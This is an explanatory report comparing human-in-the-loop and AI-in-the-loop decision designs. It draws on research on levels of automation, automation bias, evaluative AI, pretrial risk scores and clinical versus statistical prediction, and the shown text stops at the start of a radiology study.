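# Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop: when AI should make a decision and when it should help a person make it

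## What the two terms mean and where the distinction comes from

Human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop are two ways for a person and an AI system to share a decision. In a human-in-the-loop system, the AI drives the decision, and people supply corrections, labels or approval. In an AI-in-the-loop system, a person makes the decision, and the AI supplies information, options or warnings. Banks, hospitals, courts and employers now use software in many decisions, and the arrangement they choose affects how engineers should test the software and who is responsible for mistakes. Many researchers, however, use "human-in-the-loop" for both arrangements.

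*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two terms with a pair of examples. One is a service that recommends videos. People can intervene as allies, by correcting inappropriate content, or as adversaries, by feeding in malicious content. Either way, the software uses the feedback, optimises its own objective and picks the video to show.

In the other example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for pain from a knee injury. The patient has diabetes and steroids can raise blood sugar, so an AI system suggests that the physician reconsider. She may answer that the pain is acute and that relieving it comes first. Or she may reply that the patient never told her about the diabetes, and change the prescription.

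The two programs work in much the same way internally. Each takes in what a person knows, updates its constraints and computes a suggestion. They differ in who has the authority to decide. The recommender determines what viewers see, however rich the feedback it receives, whereas the physician chooses what her patient takes. Natarajan and colleagues also point out that the physician's practice exists with or without the AI. If the recommender had no AI, people would have nothing to correct.

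### Control, bias and evaluation

Natarajan and colleagues draw three differences from these examples, the first of which is control. They describe human-in-the-loop systems as generally autonomous agents that may ask people for specific help. Much of machine learning fits this description. In active learning, a program asks a person to label the examples it is least certain about, so that it needs fewer labels to reach a given accuracy. In other methods, experts write rules that constrain what the program learns. The person helps the model reach a better solution, but the model still makes the decision. An AI-in-the-loop system is introduced into a decision process that people already run. The AI summarizes information from several sources and presents the allowable actions with their possible consequences, and the person chooses among them.

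Both systems inherit any bias in the historical data, but further bias enters them at different points. In a human-in-the-loop system, the people who teach or correct the model add their own bias, and an adversary can add deliberate falsehoods, so the system has to estimate how credible each person is. In an AI-in-the-loop system, human bias also enters when a person interprets the model's output. For example, a physician who already favours steroids may trust the software only when it agrees with her. Designers of these systems therefore worry more about transparency, explanation and the credibility of data sources. The paper is not quite consistent about this. One passage traces bias in AI-in-the-loop systems mainly to data and models, while a later one, which fits the physician example better, adds human interpretation.

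How a system should be evaluated depends on who controls the decision. Engineers usually score a model by its accuracy, its precision (the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly) and its recall (the share of cases needing a flag that get one). These measures suit a human-in-the-loop system reasonably well, because the model's output is the decision. When an AI advises a physician, they measure only the quality of the advice. A prescription checker could be right about nearly every drug and still not improve any patient's health if physicians dismiss its warnings. Natarajan and colleagues want AI-in-the-loop systems judged by their effect on the person and on the wider goal, such as health outcomes. They also call for ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component and measure how much worse the whole system performs. They consider these studies useful for human-in-the-loop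 systems and essential for AI-in-the-loop ones. Removing the AI itself is often the most informative test, because it shows how well the person does without it.

One kind of system can also be used within the other. Natarajan and colleagues generally favour collaboration, but they accept that identifying drug interactions is a well-defined problem that suits a human-in-the-loop design. For general diagnosis, which is much less well defined, they want the physician in charge. A physician may well use an interaction checker while making a diagnosis, so whether a system is human-in-the-loop depends on which task is being considered.

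### From levels of automation to AI in the loop

Engineers were dividing decisions between people and computers long before machine learning became common. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Deep water was dangerous for divers, the remote arms of the time were clumsy, and fully autonomous robots did not exist. So the practical course was to let a computer act by itself for short periods while an operator watched and took over when necessary. This raised the question of how much to hand over to the computer.

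The report gave its name to a scale of ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person does everything. As the levels rise, the computer offers options, then recommends one, then carries it out subject to some form of human consent. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

A single number does not show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different level. On this scheme, the physician's assistant is highly automated in analysis but hardly at all in the choice of action, whereas the video recommender is highly automated throughout. Parasuraman and colleagues also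 warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently carrying out a function that a human formerly carried out. For decisions, that means the AI completes a case without a person having to decide it. Collaboration means that a person and an AI both contribute to the same case. Decision support is the older and broader name for software that informs or advises someone making a decision.

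The reversal of the phrase "human in the loop" came from research on courts. Judges in the United States increasingly consult risk assessments, which are statistical estimates of the chance that a defendant released before trial will miss the court date or be arrested again. Computer scientists had worked hard to make these scores accurate and fair, but Green and Chen (2019) objected in *Disparate Interactions* that judges make the decision, not the scores. They wrote that people in human-in-the-loop computing label photos and correct errors to improve the computer's performance, whereas the algorithm in pretrial release is there to improve a human decision. They called this "algorithm-in-the-loop" and argued that researchers should measure the person's decision as the outcome.

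Their experiment shows what that change of outcome involves. They built a risk score from the records of 47,141 released defendants, and 554 online workers, none of them recruited as judges, then estimated the risk for 25 defendants each. A random part of the group saw the score. Each estimate earned a reward of

1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. An estimate of 50% for someone who kept to the terms thus earns 0.75. The participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score itself. Of those who described their strategy, the ten who followed the score completely averaged 0.81 and the nine who ignored it averaged 0.77. The much larger groups who mixed the score with their own judgement averaged 0.79. The groups at the two extremes are tiny, but a test of the algorithm alone would have revealed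 nothing about any of this.

The term "AI-in-the-loop" was in use by 2022. *KnowledgeShovel* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes software for geoscientists who copy measurements from published papers into databases. Interviews with twelve people from nine research groups showed that, with the human-in-the-loop approach, labelling enough papers to train a precise model took about as much work as extracting the data by hand, and the researchers still had to proofread the model's output. So Zhang and colleagues kept the researchers' own workflow, added general-purpose models to help with it, and drew the two designs side by side, labelled "human-in-the-loop" and "AI-in-the-loop".

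That autumn, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) adopted "AI in the loop" as a slogan. According to Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* (2022), practitioners who speak of a human in the loop suggest that the model runs with minimal human influence. Russ Altman, who co-hosted the institute's November conference, wanted human control to be the default. The invitation, Stanford HAI's *2022 HAI Fall Conference on AI in the Loop* (2022), described people as in charge and the AI as "in-the-loop".

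Natarajan and colleagues brought the contrast to machine-learning researchers. Their references go back to John McCarthy's 1959 "advice taker", a proposed program that would accept advice from people, but include neither Green and Chen nor the literature on levels of automation. Separate research communities seem to have arrived at the same reversal, each by noticing that its evaluations had left out the person who decides.

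### Conflicting uses

Later authors have not settled on one usage. Schöning and Westerkamp (2023), in *AI-in-the-Loop*, use that term for nearly the opposite arrangement. In their design for embedded devices, the AI does most of the work and prompts the user only when its answer is uncertain or it detects a safety-critical situation. Natarajan and colleagues would call that human-in-the-loop.

Other work keeps the contrast but draws the line differently. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025) distinguishes the two by workload. In an AI-in-the-loop process people do most of the work, while in a human-in-the-loop process the AI does most of it and people validate the results. Whoever does most of the work often has authority over the decision too, but not always. In the paper's extraction tool, the AI finds each data point and a researcher checks every one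 against the source, so the AI does most of the work but the researcher has the final say on each item. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) stays closer to Natarajan and colleagues. Its human-in-the-loop system works autonomously and passes exceptions to a person, while in its AI-in-the-loop system the planner remains the primary actor.

"Human in the loop", the older term, causes more trouble because many authors use it to mean that a person has a strong role. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), it means continuous, active human participation in critical decisions. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, adopts a three-part scheme from earlier research, in which a person in the loop influences every decision cycle, a person on the loop monitors and intervenes only when needed, and a person out of the loop has no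 part in control. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) goes further, defining a human in the loop as someone who carries out the task in place of the AI and a human on the loop as someone who reviews what the AI has produced.

The phrase "human in the loop" in a product description could refer to an expert who does the work, a reviewer, or someone who labelled training data a year earlier. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition, in which the human has input "at some level", and dismisses it as too vague to mean anything in practice. It recommends against starting from the loop metaphor at all.

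### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) keeps the familiar terms but defines them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

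The test draws its line between levels 5 and 6 of the old scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. For Baum and Laux this changes the kind of role the human has, though on the scale it is just one more step towards machine authority. If the operator leaves the room, the machine still acts at level 6 but not at level 5. An output that needs a mandatory sign-off therefore depends on the human, however routine the sign-off has become. Someone who watches an output and lets it pass makes no causal difference to it if the process does not require their approval.

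Switches also differ in timing. An operator at a live dashboard can stop a decision before it takes effect, while an auditor who reads the logs every week can only change later decisions. A person can also set limits in advance and revise them based on how the system behaves. A driver may have several of these roles in one car. The driver is a gate for lane changes if the car needs confirmation to make them, and a switch for routing if the car picks its own route but accepts corrections. Emergency braking happens too fast for either role, though the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. As with the nested tasks of Natarajan and colleagues, the classification depends on which process is being classified.

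The test labels the two opening examples differently from Natarajan and colleagues. No prescription exists until the physician writes one, so Baum and Laux would say that she is in the loop for prescribing. Natarajan and colleagues call the same arrangement AI-in-the-loop. If the process is only the checking of prescriptions she has already entered, the software issues its warning without further action from her, and she is at most on the loop because she can override the warning.

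The recommender is the reverse case. It keeps showing videos whether or not anyone corrects it, so the people who correct it are switches. Baum and Laux would place them on the loop, while Natarajan and colleagues call the system human-in-the-loop. A moderator can change a single decision by removing a video before viewers see it, or change later decisions through reports that only retrain the model. The two vocabularies agree if the service requires a moderator to approve each video that the AI selects. The system is then human-in-the-loop for Natarajan and colleagues because the AI still drives the selection, and the moderator is a gate because no video appears without her approval.

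Baum and Laux, whose larger concern is what the law should mean by human oversight, classify systems by whether the output can occur without the person, while Natarajan and colleagues classify them by who makes the decision. This report uses Natarajan and colleagues' definitions because they are more useful for choosing between automation and advice. The AI drives the decision in a human-in-the-loop system, and the person makes it in an AI-in-the-loop system. The report follows Baum and Laux in using "human-on-the-loop" for an arrangement in which the system acts by default and a person can stop or change what it does.

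The gate test is useful because it relies on a fact about the process rather than on anyone's claim about who is in charge. But it cannot show whether the person at the gate thinks about the decision. A physician who accepts every suggestion is as much a gate as one who weighs each case. To address this, Baum and Laux separately distinguish people who could have formed the same judgement by independent means from people whose judgement depends on what the system shows them. Their example of the first is a judge who weighs a risk score alongside the law and the facts of the case, and their example of the second is a surgeon who sees the boundaries of tissue only through an augmented-reality display. Both are gates, but only the judge can independently check the software.

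### Terms for the results

Researchers compare the combination of a person and an AI with two baselines, the person alone and the AI alone. When the combination does better than the person alone, many papers call this "human augmentation". Synergy is a stricter standard that requires the combination to beat both baselines. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, which added loan applications to the pretrial cases, found that almost every way of presenting a risk score made people's predictions more accurate, which is a gain over the person alone. But in the earlier experiment, people who saw the score still did worse than the score itself, so there was no synergy.

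Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, which is different from relying on advice heavily. In their first experiment, Green and Chen measured how far the score moved people's estimates, on a scale from 0 (they disregarded it) to 1 (they adopted it). The average was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgement. The score was the better predictor, so giving it even more weight would have improved their estimates on average. To avoid over-reliance, people have to recognise when the advice is wrong. Green and Chen's participants could not reliably judge how accurate the score was, or how accurate they were themselves.

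Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, including one's own correct judgement, and it produces over-reliance. It leads to errors of omission, when people fail to notice that the system has gone wrong, and errors of commission, when they follow it without considering information that contradicts it. A physician who assumes a prescription is safe because no warning appeared risks an error of omission. If she withdraws a drug because of a mistaken warning, even though the patient's chart in front of her contains the correct information, she makes an error of commission.

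## The case for keeping the person in charge

Russ Altman, who hosted Stanford's 2022 conference with James Landay, told Stanford HAI that making human control the default meant using autonomous AI "only rarely under special circumstances". He was discussing technology good enough to fly a plane or make a diagnosis by itself and still preferred a doctor with a useful AI assistant, so his position does not depend on AI performing badly.

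A default like this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take a decision away from a person. Altman rejected a company making more money as a justification, but he did not say which circumstances would justify autonomy. He expected the conference speakers to disagree about whether engineers could follow general principles or would have to judge each case.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Wei Xu argues that people must keep the final decision in many applications because current AI performs poorly on unfamiliar data and lacks causal understanding. Xu also holds that people should lead because AI ought to serve them. Better models would weaken only the argument from AI's limitations.

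*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) adopts the distinction used by Natarajan and colleagues but treats AI-in-the-loop as typical of early-stage systems, before designers let the AI drive decisions. Natarajan and colleagues want designers to move the other way, toward keeping the person in charge. They accept that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, fit human-in-the-loop use more easily, because the model produces the text and the user only approves or rejects it. In their view, such models will remain reactive until they can infer more accurately what the user wants and believes.

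### Deploying AI as an intervention

An AI-in-the-loop system changes a process that people already run. Natarajan and colleagues therefore want designers to establish before deployment whether the task needs AI at all, whether the benefit would be speed or better results, what could go wrong, and how to measure any improvement. Knowing a model's accuracy is not enough to answer any of these questions.

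*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) shows how an accurate model can harm patients. Suppose a model predicts how long people with advanced lung cancer will live, based on how fast their tumours grew before treatment. It correctly predicts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours. A clinician who sees such a prediction may withhold palliative radiotherapy, thinking the patient will not live long enough to benefit. But fast-growing tumours are more susceptible to radiation, so these patients had the most to gain from it. Without it they die sooner, as the model predicted, so a new check of the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong.

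The model learned from patients whom doctors had treated under the old policy, and its predictions assume that doctors will keep treating people the same way. Using the predictions to choose treatments breaks that assumption. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend cluster randomised trials, in which researchers give the model to randomly chosen groups of clinicians and compare patients' outcomes across groups. A cheaper method reuses data from an ordinary trial that assigned treatments at random. Researchers average the outcomes of the patients whose treatment happened to match the one a model-based rule would have recommended. This estimates how well the rule would work if clinicians always followed it, which they may not.

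Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, add that the result also depends on when in a patient's care the clinic uses the software. They give the example of a model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test. Doctors confirm the disease with a far more expensive test, an echocardiogram, so researchers have reliable labels only for patients who had both. If the clinic runs the model only on patients already booked for an echocardiogram, it may avoid some unnecessary scans but will not find the people whom doctors have missed. Running it on everyone who has an electrocardiogram could find them. But the disease is not equally common in that wider group, so the share of the model's alarms that are correct will differ from the share measured in testing.

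This is a good argument for measuring patients' health instead of model accuracy, but it does not show that a person should make the decision. The clinician in the lung cancer example was in charge throughout and still harmed patients by acting on an accurate prediction. If a trial found that patients did better under an autonomous system than under unaided physicians, the autonomous system would be the better choice by the same standard. To conclude that a person should be in charge, Natarajan and colleagues need the further premise that people contribute something to the decision that the model lacks.

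### Well-defined tasks inside badly defined ones

Natarajan and colleagues base their case for keeping the person in charge on context. They argue that automation works best where the task is well defined, and that people are most needed where nobody has defined it yet or nobody can. A designer who treats prescribing as an automated task might build a model of drugs, doses and diagnoses that leaves out a patient's acute pain, or the possibility that the patient forgot to mention having diabetes. They warn of such "abstraction errors", in which designers leave out something that matters because they misunderstood what kind of system they were building. The designers then also test the system against the wrong criteria, so they may not notice the omission until after deployment.

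To make the distinction concrete, they pair tasks from six fields. Three of the pairs are:

| Field | Automate (human-in-the-loop) | Collaborate (AI-in-the-loop) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease: the AI analyses patient data such as brain scans and detects anomalies | Treatment planning: the AI generates candidate plans, and the physician selects and tailors one |
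| Finance | Fraud detection: the AI flags suspicious transactions, and people confirm | Investment advice: the AI supplies analyses and recommendations, and the adviser decides on the strategy |
| Education | Grading: the AI gives feedback on common mistakes, and the instructor sets the grading scheme and reviews uncertain cases | Curriculum updates: the AI analyses students' progress, and teachers adapt the lessons |

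The tasks in the middle column mostly have an answer that someone could later check. Those on the right also involve choosing between goals, such as a longer life and a more comfortable one. A task in the middle column is usually part of one on the right, as checking for drug interactions is part of general diagnosis. Similarly, in software engineering, developers make the design decisions but can automate the search for security vulnerabilities.

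The paper is a "blue sky" proposal and reports no experiment, so it does not show that tasks go better under the labels it gives them. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. The paper lists early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease under automation, but recommends that general diagnosis stay with the physician. It describes the Alzheimer's task as detecting an anomaly in a scan, which is only part of diagnosing a disease. Automation is a reasonable label for that detection, but by the paper's own reasoning, the physician should be in charge of deciding what to tell a patient and what to do next.

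The fraud example is harder to classify. A person confirms each flag, so the person seems to make the final decision with the AI's help. Natarajan and colleagues could reply that the AI still drives the process because it selects which transactions people review, and nobody reviews a fraudulent payment it misses. They could also point out that they present the entries as subtasks, and that nesting already allows the label to change with the size of the task.

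Both replies are fair, but the appeal to nesting makes the rule hard to test. Critics can wait to see whether an automated system succeeds or fails before saying whether its task was well defined or drawn too widely. The rule would be more useful if designers had to set the task's boundary in advance, for example by naming the action that follows from the AI's output and the person who can refuse to take it. In fraud detection, freezing a customer's account and adding a payment to a review queue would then count as separate tasks and could receive different labels.

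### A planning system in which officers approve every change

The same difficulty arises in a system explicitly designed as AI-in-the-loop. UK planning authorities must publish the documents in each planning application, but data protection law requires them to protect the personal information in those documents. Officers spend much of their time removing it by hand. Lars Malmqvist and Robin Barber describe software for this work in *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*.

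When a document arrives, the software converts each page to an image and sends the images to a vision-language model, which can interpret pictures as well as text. Ordinary code then checks that the model's answer has the expected format and filters out likely false alarms. If the answer is unusable, the software can try again with a more explicit prompt. The results appear in the planning software officers already use, and a permanent log records each step.

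The officer's next step depends on the job. For record-keeping, the software fills in fields such as the title, date and scale, and the officer checks them against the document, corrects them and saves the record. For personal information, the software lists every name, address or signature it finds, with a confidence score, and removes only the items that the officer confirms. For site plans, the officer chooses what to look for, such as a north arrow or a scale bar, and the software draws boxes around what it finds. A fixed rule can then check that the plan has a north arrow and an accepted scale, such as 1:1250, but the officer can override the result. The software uses officers' corrections to choose which uncertain cases need more human review, but it can never approve its own suggestions.

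Malmqvist and Barber tested an early version of the software on 440 documents. The median handling time was 35 seconds per document with the software and 65 seconds without it, and officers accepted 92% of its suggestions. The software found 97% of names, 94% of addresses and 92% of signatures. This was a controlled test, done before the pilot at four authorities began in autumn 2025.

The figures for personal information show a weakness in the design. A signature that the software misses does not appear on the officer's list, so an officer who only works through the list will publish it. Malmqvist and Barber do not report how much personal information remained in the documents after officers had reviewed them, which is the most important result on the outcome standard. This part of the system also closely resembles fraud detection as Natarajan and colleagues describe it, where an AI flags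 items and a person confirms them. If fraud detection is human-in-the-loop because the AI selects what people look at, then so is this part of the system. The record-keeping part fits the AI-in-the-loop label better, because the officer can see every field whether or not the software filled it in correctly.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In the planning system, the officer starts from the machine's answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that starting there is itself a problem. People who receive a recommendation tend to either ignore it or fixate on it, and explaining why the machine chose it does little to help them consider alternatives. He compares a friend called Bluster, who always says what you should do and then defends it, with one called Prudence, who asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against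 it. Most current tools work like Bluster, and Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which would work like Prudence.

His model is how experts reach a diagnosis. They form a few hypotheses, look for evidence for and against each one, and revise. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best performers settled on an early hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Those who kept an open mind about everything did little better than those who fixated on their first idea.

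Miller's sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions shows how this would work. The software narrows seven possible conditions to three plausible ones without ranking them. The doctor picks one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma. The screen shows that the lesion's colour, its scarring and its position on the back support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then examine the other two the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool like this for images of skin lesions.

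When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. That is weak evidence about what people will use. Miller also cites experiments on cognitive forcing designs, which make people form their own answer before they see the AI's. These designs reduced over-reliance somewhat, but participants liked them least. He classes cognitive forcing with Bluster because the AI still gives its answer after a pause.

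Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put evaluative AI to a controlled test. They measured evidence by how much a feature x should change one's confidence in a hypothesis h:

weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

If good construction is twice as common among high-priced houses as among others, it adds a weight of log 2, or about 0.69, in favour of a high price. A feature half as common among high-priced houses as among others has a weight of −0.69. If the features are independent within each group, a person can add their weights. She can also disregard a feature she considers irrelevant, such as dense hair in a photograph of a skin lesion, by giving it a weight of zero.

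The 302 participants, none of them recruited as experts, judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. Participants who saw no prediction agreed with the model 53% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 74% for those who saw one. They also disagreed with it more often when it was right (24% compared with 18%). Their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better, and they took no longer.

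The balance between these effects depends on how accurate the model is. Le and colleagues chose houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people less likely to follow it. Withholding the prediction improved results by about 21 percentage points on the houses the model got wrong and worsened them by about 7 points on those it got right. If those rates held for other models, and everyone who departed from a wrong prediction picked the correct price, showing the prediction would produce more correct answers than withholding it once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Beyond Recommender*, that the best role for the AI varied with its performance. When the AI performed poorly, having it analyse the options could be preferable to having it recommend an answer.

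Evidence can still mislead people when the AI withholds its answer. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price although the true price was high, and the participants relied on the evidence and chose the wrong price.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects that accuracy scores miss. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, with help from AI outputs that were right 70% of the time. From each person's hit rate H (the share of real themes accepted) and false alarm rate F (the share of absent themes accepted), they calculated

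d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)],

where Z converts a proportion into units of the standard normal distribution. The first number measures how well someone tells real themes from absent ones, and the second how much evidence they require before saying yes. Someone who accepts 84% of real themes and 16% of absent ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. Someone who accepts 50% and 2% discriminates about equally well but has a c of about 1, because they demand more evidence.

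Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, including the group with no AI. But participants who saw recommendations required less evidence than the unaided group. Their decision threshold, c, was lower by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on the design. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as unaided people. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias, and in their example of forensic analysts identifying suspects, it would mean more false accusations. But the unaided participants were very cautious (their estimated baseline for c was 1.16), so a lower threshold could be an improvement in work where a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. Exploring the evidence also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a bare recommendation.

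Clinicians working under time pressure seem to have benefited from AI recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 clinicians decided whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. When a display organised the patient's information and added a recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times those without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With the organised information alone, the odds were 1.26 times those without AI (0.79 to 1.98), so it may not have helped. The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant.

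This study suggests that a person can stay in charge and still benefit from a recommendation, though it did not quite test Miller's proposal, because the display did not set out evidence for and against each option. Many participants had already chosen an answer when the recommendation appeared, and several said that a conflicting one made them stop and reconsider. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong, but participants switched to a wrong answer after a wrong recommendation in only two decisions. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one after a correct recommendation in 15 decisions.

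An AI can also let the person reason first and then comment on that reasoning. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 21 people a simulated investment portfolio to adjust. One assistant recommended funds. The other asked participants to write out their plan and reasons, then inserted feedback into their text. Participants built slightly better diversified portfolios with the second assistant, but it took more mental effort and offered fewer new ideas, and they were evenly split on which assistant they preferred. According to *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which draws on the same study, participants tended to blame the recommending assistant for disappointing results and seemed to feel more ownership of decisions they had first explained themselves.

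Because evaluative AI takes extra effort, Miller intends it only for medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up infrequently, where a person is accountable for the result and has time to explore the options. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions an organisation has to make at scale.

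## The case for automating what AI does better

The argument for keeping people in charge depends on their adding something to a decision that the model lacks. Psychologists tested this long before modern AI by giving an expert and a simple formula the same facts about a person and comparing their predictions. The formula was usually at least as accurate. Advocates of automation conclude that if a system is more accurate than the people overseeing it, letting them change its answers will make the results worse on average.

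### Clinical and statistical prediction

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, someone reaches a judgement by thinking the case over informally, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the same data into a prediction. Statistical rules are mechanical rules based on how often things happened in the past. Even with the mechanical method, a person may have to collect the data, for example by interviewing a patient and recording how she behaves.

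*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes an early test involving parole. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to score prisoners on 21 factors, such as age, offence and whether they had held a job. Each factor counted as 0 or 1, and Burgess added them up. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

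Burgess also compared his rule with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists, and it did about as well as the better of them on each measure. When predicting that a man was unlikely to violate parole, the first psychiatrist was right 85% of the time, the second 80%, and the rule 86%. When predicting that a violation was likely, the first was right 30% of the time, the second 51%, and the rule 51%. The rule also classified every prisoner, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

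In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those made by statistical rules. He compared them only on questions with a few possible outcomes, where the clinician and the rule had the same machine-readable data. On these questions, rules were seldom worse than clinicians and often much better. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, and he did not propose doing away with clinicians.

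Later studies mostly supported his conclusion. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl wrote in a later preface to his book (quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*) that no more than 5% of the 136 studies favoured the clinician. Many of the others found little difference, which still favours mechanical methods if an expert's time is expensive.

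### Why overrides tend to cost accuracy

Comparing an expert with a rule does not show what happens when the expert sees the rule's answer and can overrule it. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl gave one reason for pessimism in a 1989 article in *Science*. A rule always gives the same answer for the same data, while a clinician's answer can vary with tiredness, recent cases or the order in which the clinician learns the facts.

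The squared-error score from Green and Chen's pretrial experiment shows what this inconsistency costs. Suppose a share q of the people with the same recorded data go on to reoffend. Someone who predicts a probability p for all of them has an average error of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

If someone predicts an outcome with probability q when its true probability is p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². Nobody can remove the first term without more information, and the second is zero only if q equals p. In a group where 30% reoffend, a rule that always predicts 30% has an average squared error of 0.21. An expert who predicts 10% for half the group and 50% for the other half, for reasons unrelated to the outcome, also averages 30% but has an average squared error of 0.25, the same as someone who predicts 50% every time.

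Recht shows that the argument extends to any score that evaluators average over many cases. With such a score, the best prediction for a person depends only on how often the outcome occurred among people with the same data. If the future resembles the past, a well-made statistical rule will be hard to beat. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that the choice of measure largely determines which method does best.

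Experts sometimes notice unusual cases that a rule misses. Meehl, who accepted this, gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A rule based on past Fridays will wrongly predict that he goes this week, but anyone who has seen the cast will know he won't. Meehl proposed checking how often clinicians are right when they declare an exception, and ignoring their exceptions if the rule has the better record on those cases.

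Overriding a rule's yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks, which is a demanding test when the rule is usually right. Suppose a rule is right in 80 cases out of 100 and an expert overrides ten at random. About eight correct predictions become wrong and two wrong ones become right, so the total falls to 74. A broken leg easily meets the test, but a feeling that this patient is different may not. An organisation that kept records of its overrides could find out which kinds of exception its staff are good at spotting and let them override the rule only for those.

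### Goals outside the score and rules that go out of date

Recht accepts Meehl's evidence but calls the contest "a rigged game" because it includes only questions with a few possible answers and judges success by the average. A family doctor or a trial judge often considers benefits that the score leaves out, and the person affected cares more about their own case than about the average one.

Advocates of automation can reply that a clinician's discretion can do harm too. Burgess hoped his rule would make parole more liberal, and a judge who is free to depart from a score out of mercy can also do so out of prejudice. Advocates can also ask anyone who invokes another goal to define it, so that a rule can be designed for it and researchers can test whether people serve it better. That is reasonable for a goal such as avoiding unnecessary hospital stays, but when nobody knows how to measure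 a goal, studies of predictive accuracy give little guidance about who should decide.

A related dispute is whether group statistics apply to individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that a group's 80% reoffending rate does not give each member an 80% chance of reoffending, because each either will or won't. Ten years later the epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint about medicine. He argued that if every patient were unique, clinicians would have no basis for choosing a treatment either, because they rely on what happened to earlier patients.

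Conditions also change. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades, although they become ineffective within a few years. The reply is that experts also learned from the past, so both the expert and the rule will fail if new cases are completely unlike old ones. But populations often change gradually, and technology companies constantly retrain their models to keep up. A hospital that has not updated its risk score for ten years cannot assume the score is as accurate as it was when new.

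### Radiologists with access to an AI's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how experts combine their own judgement with a model's. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospital. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

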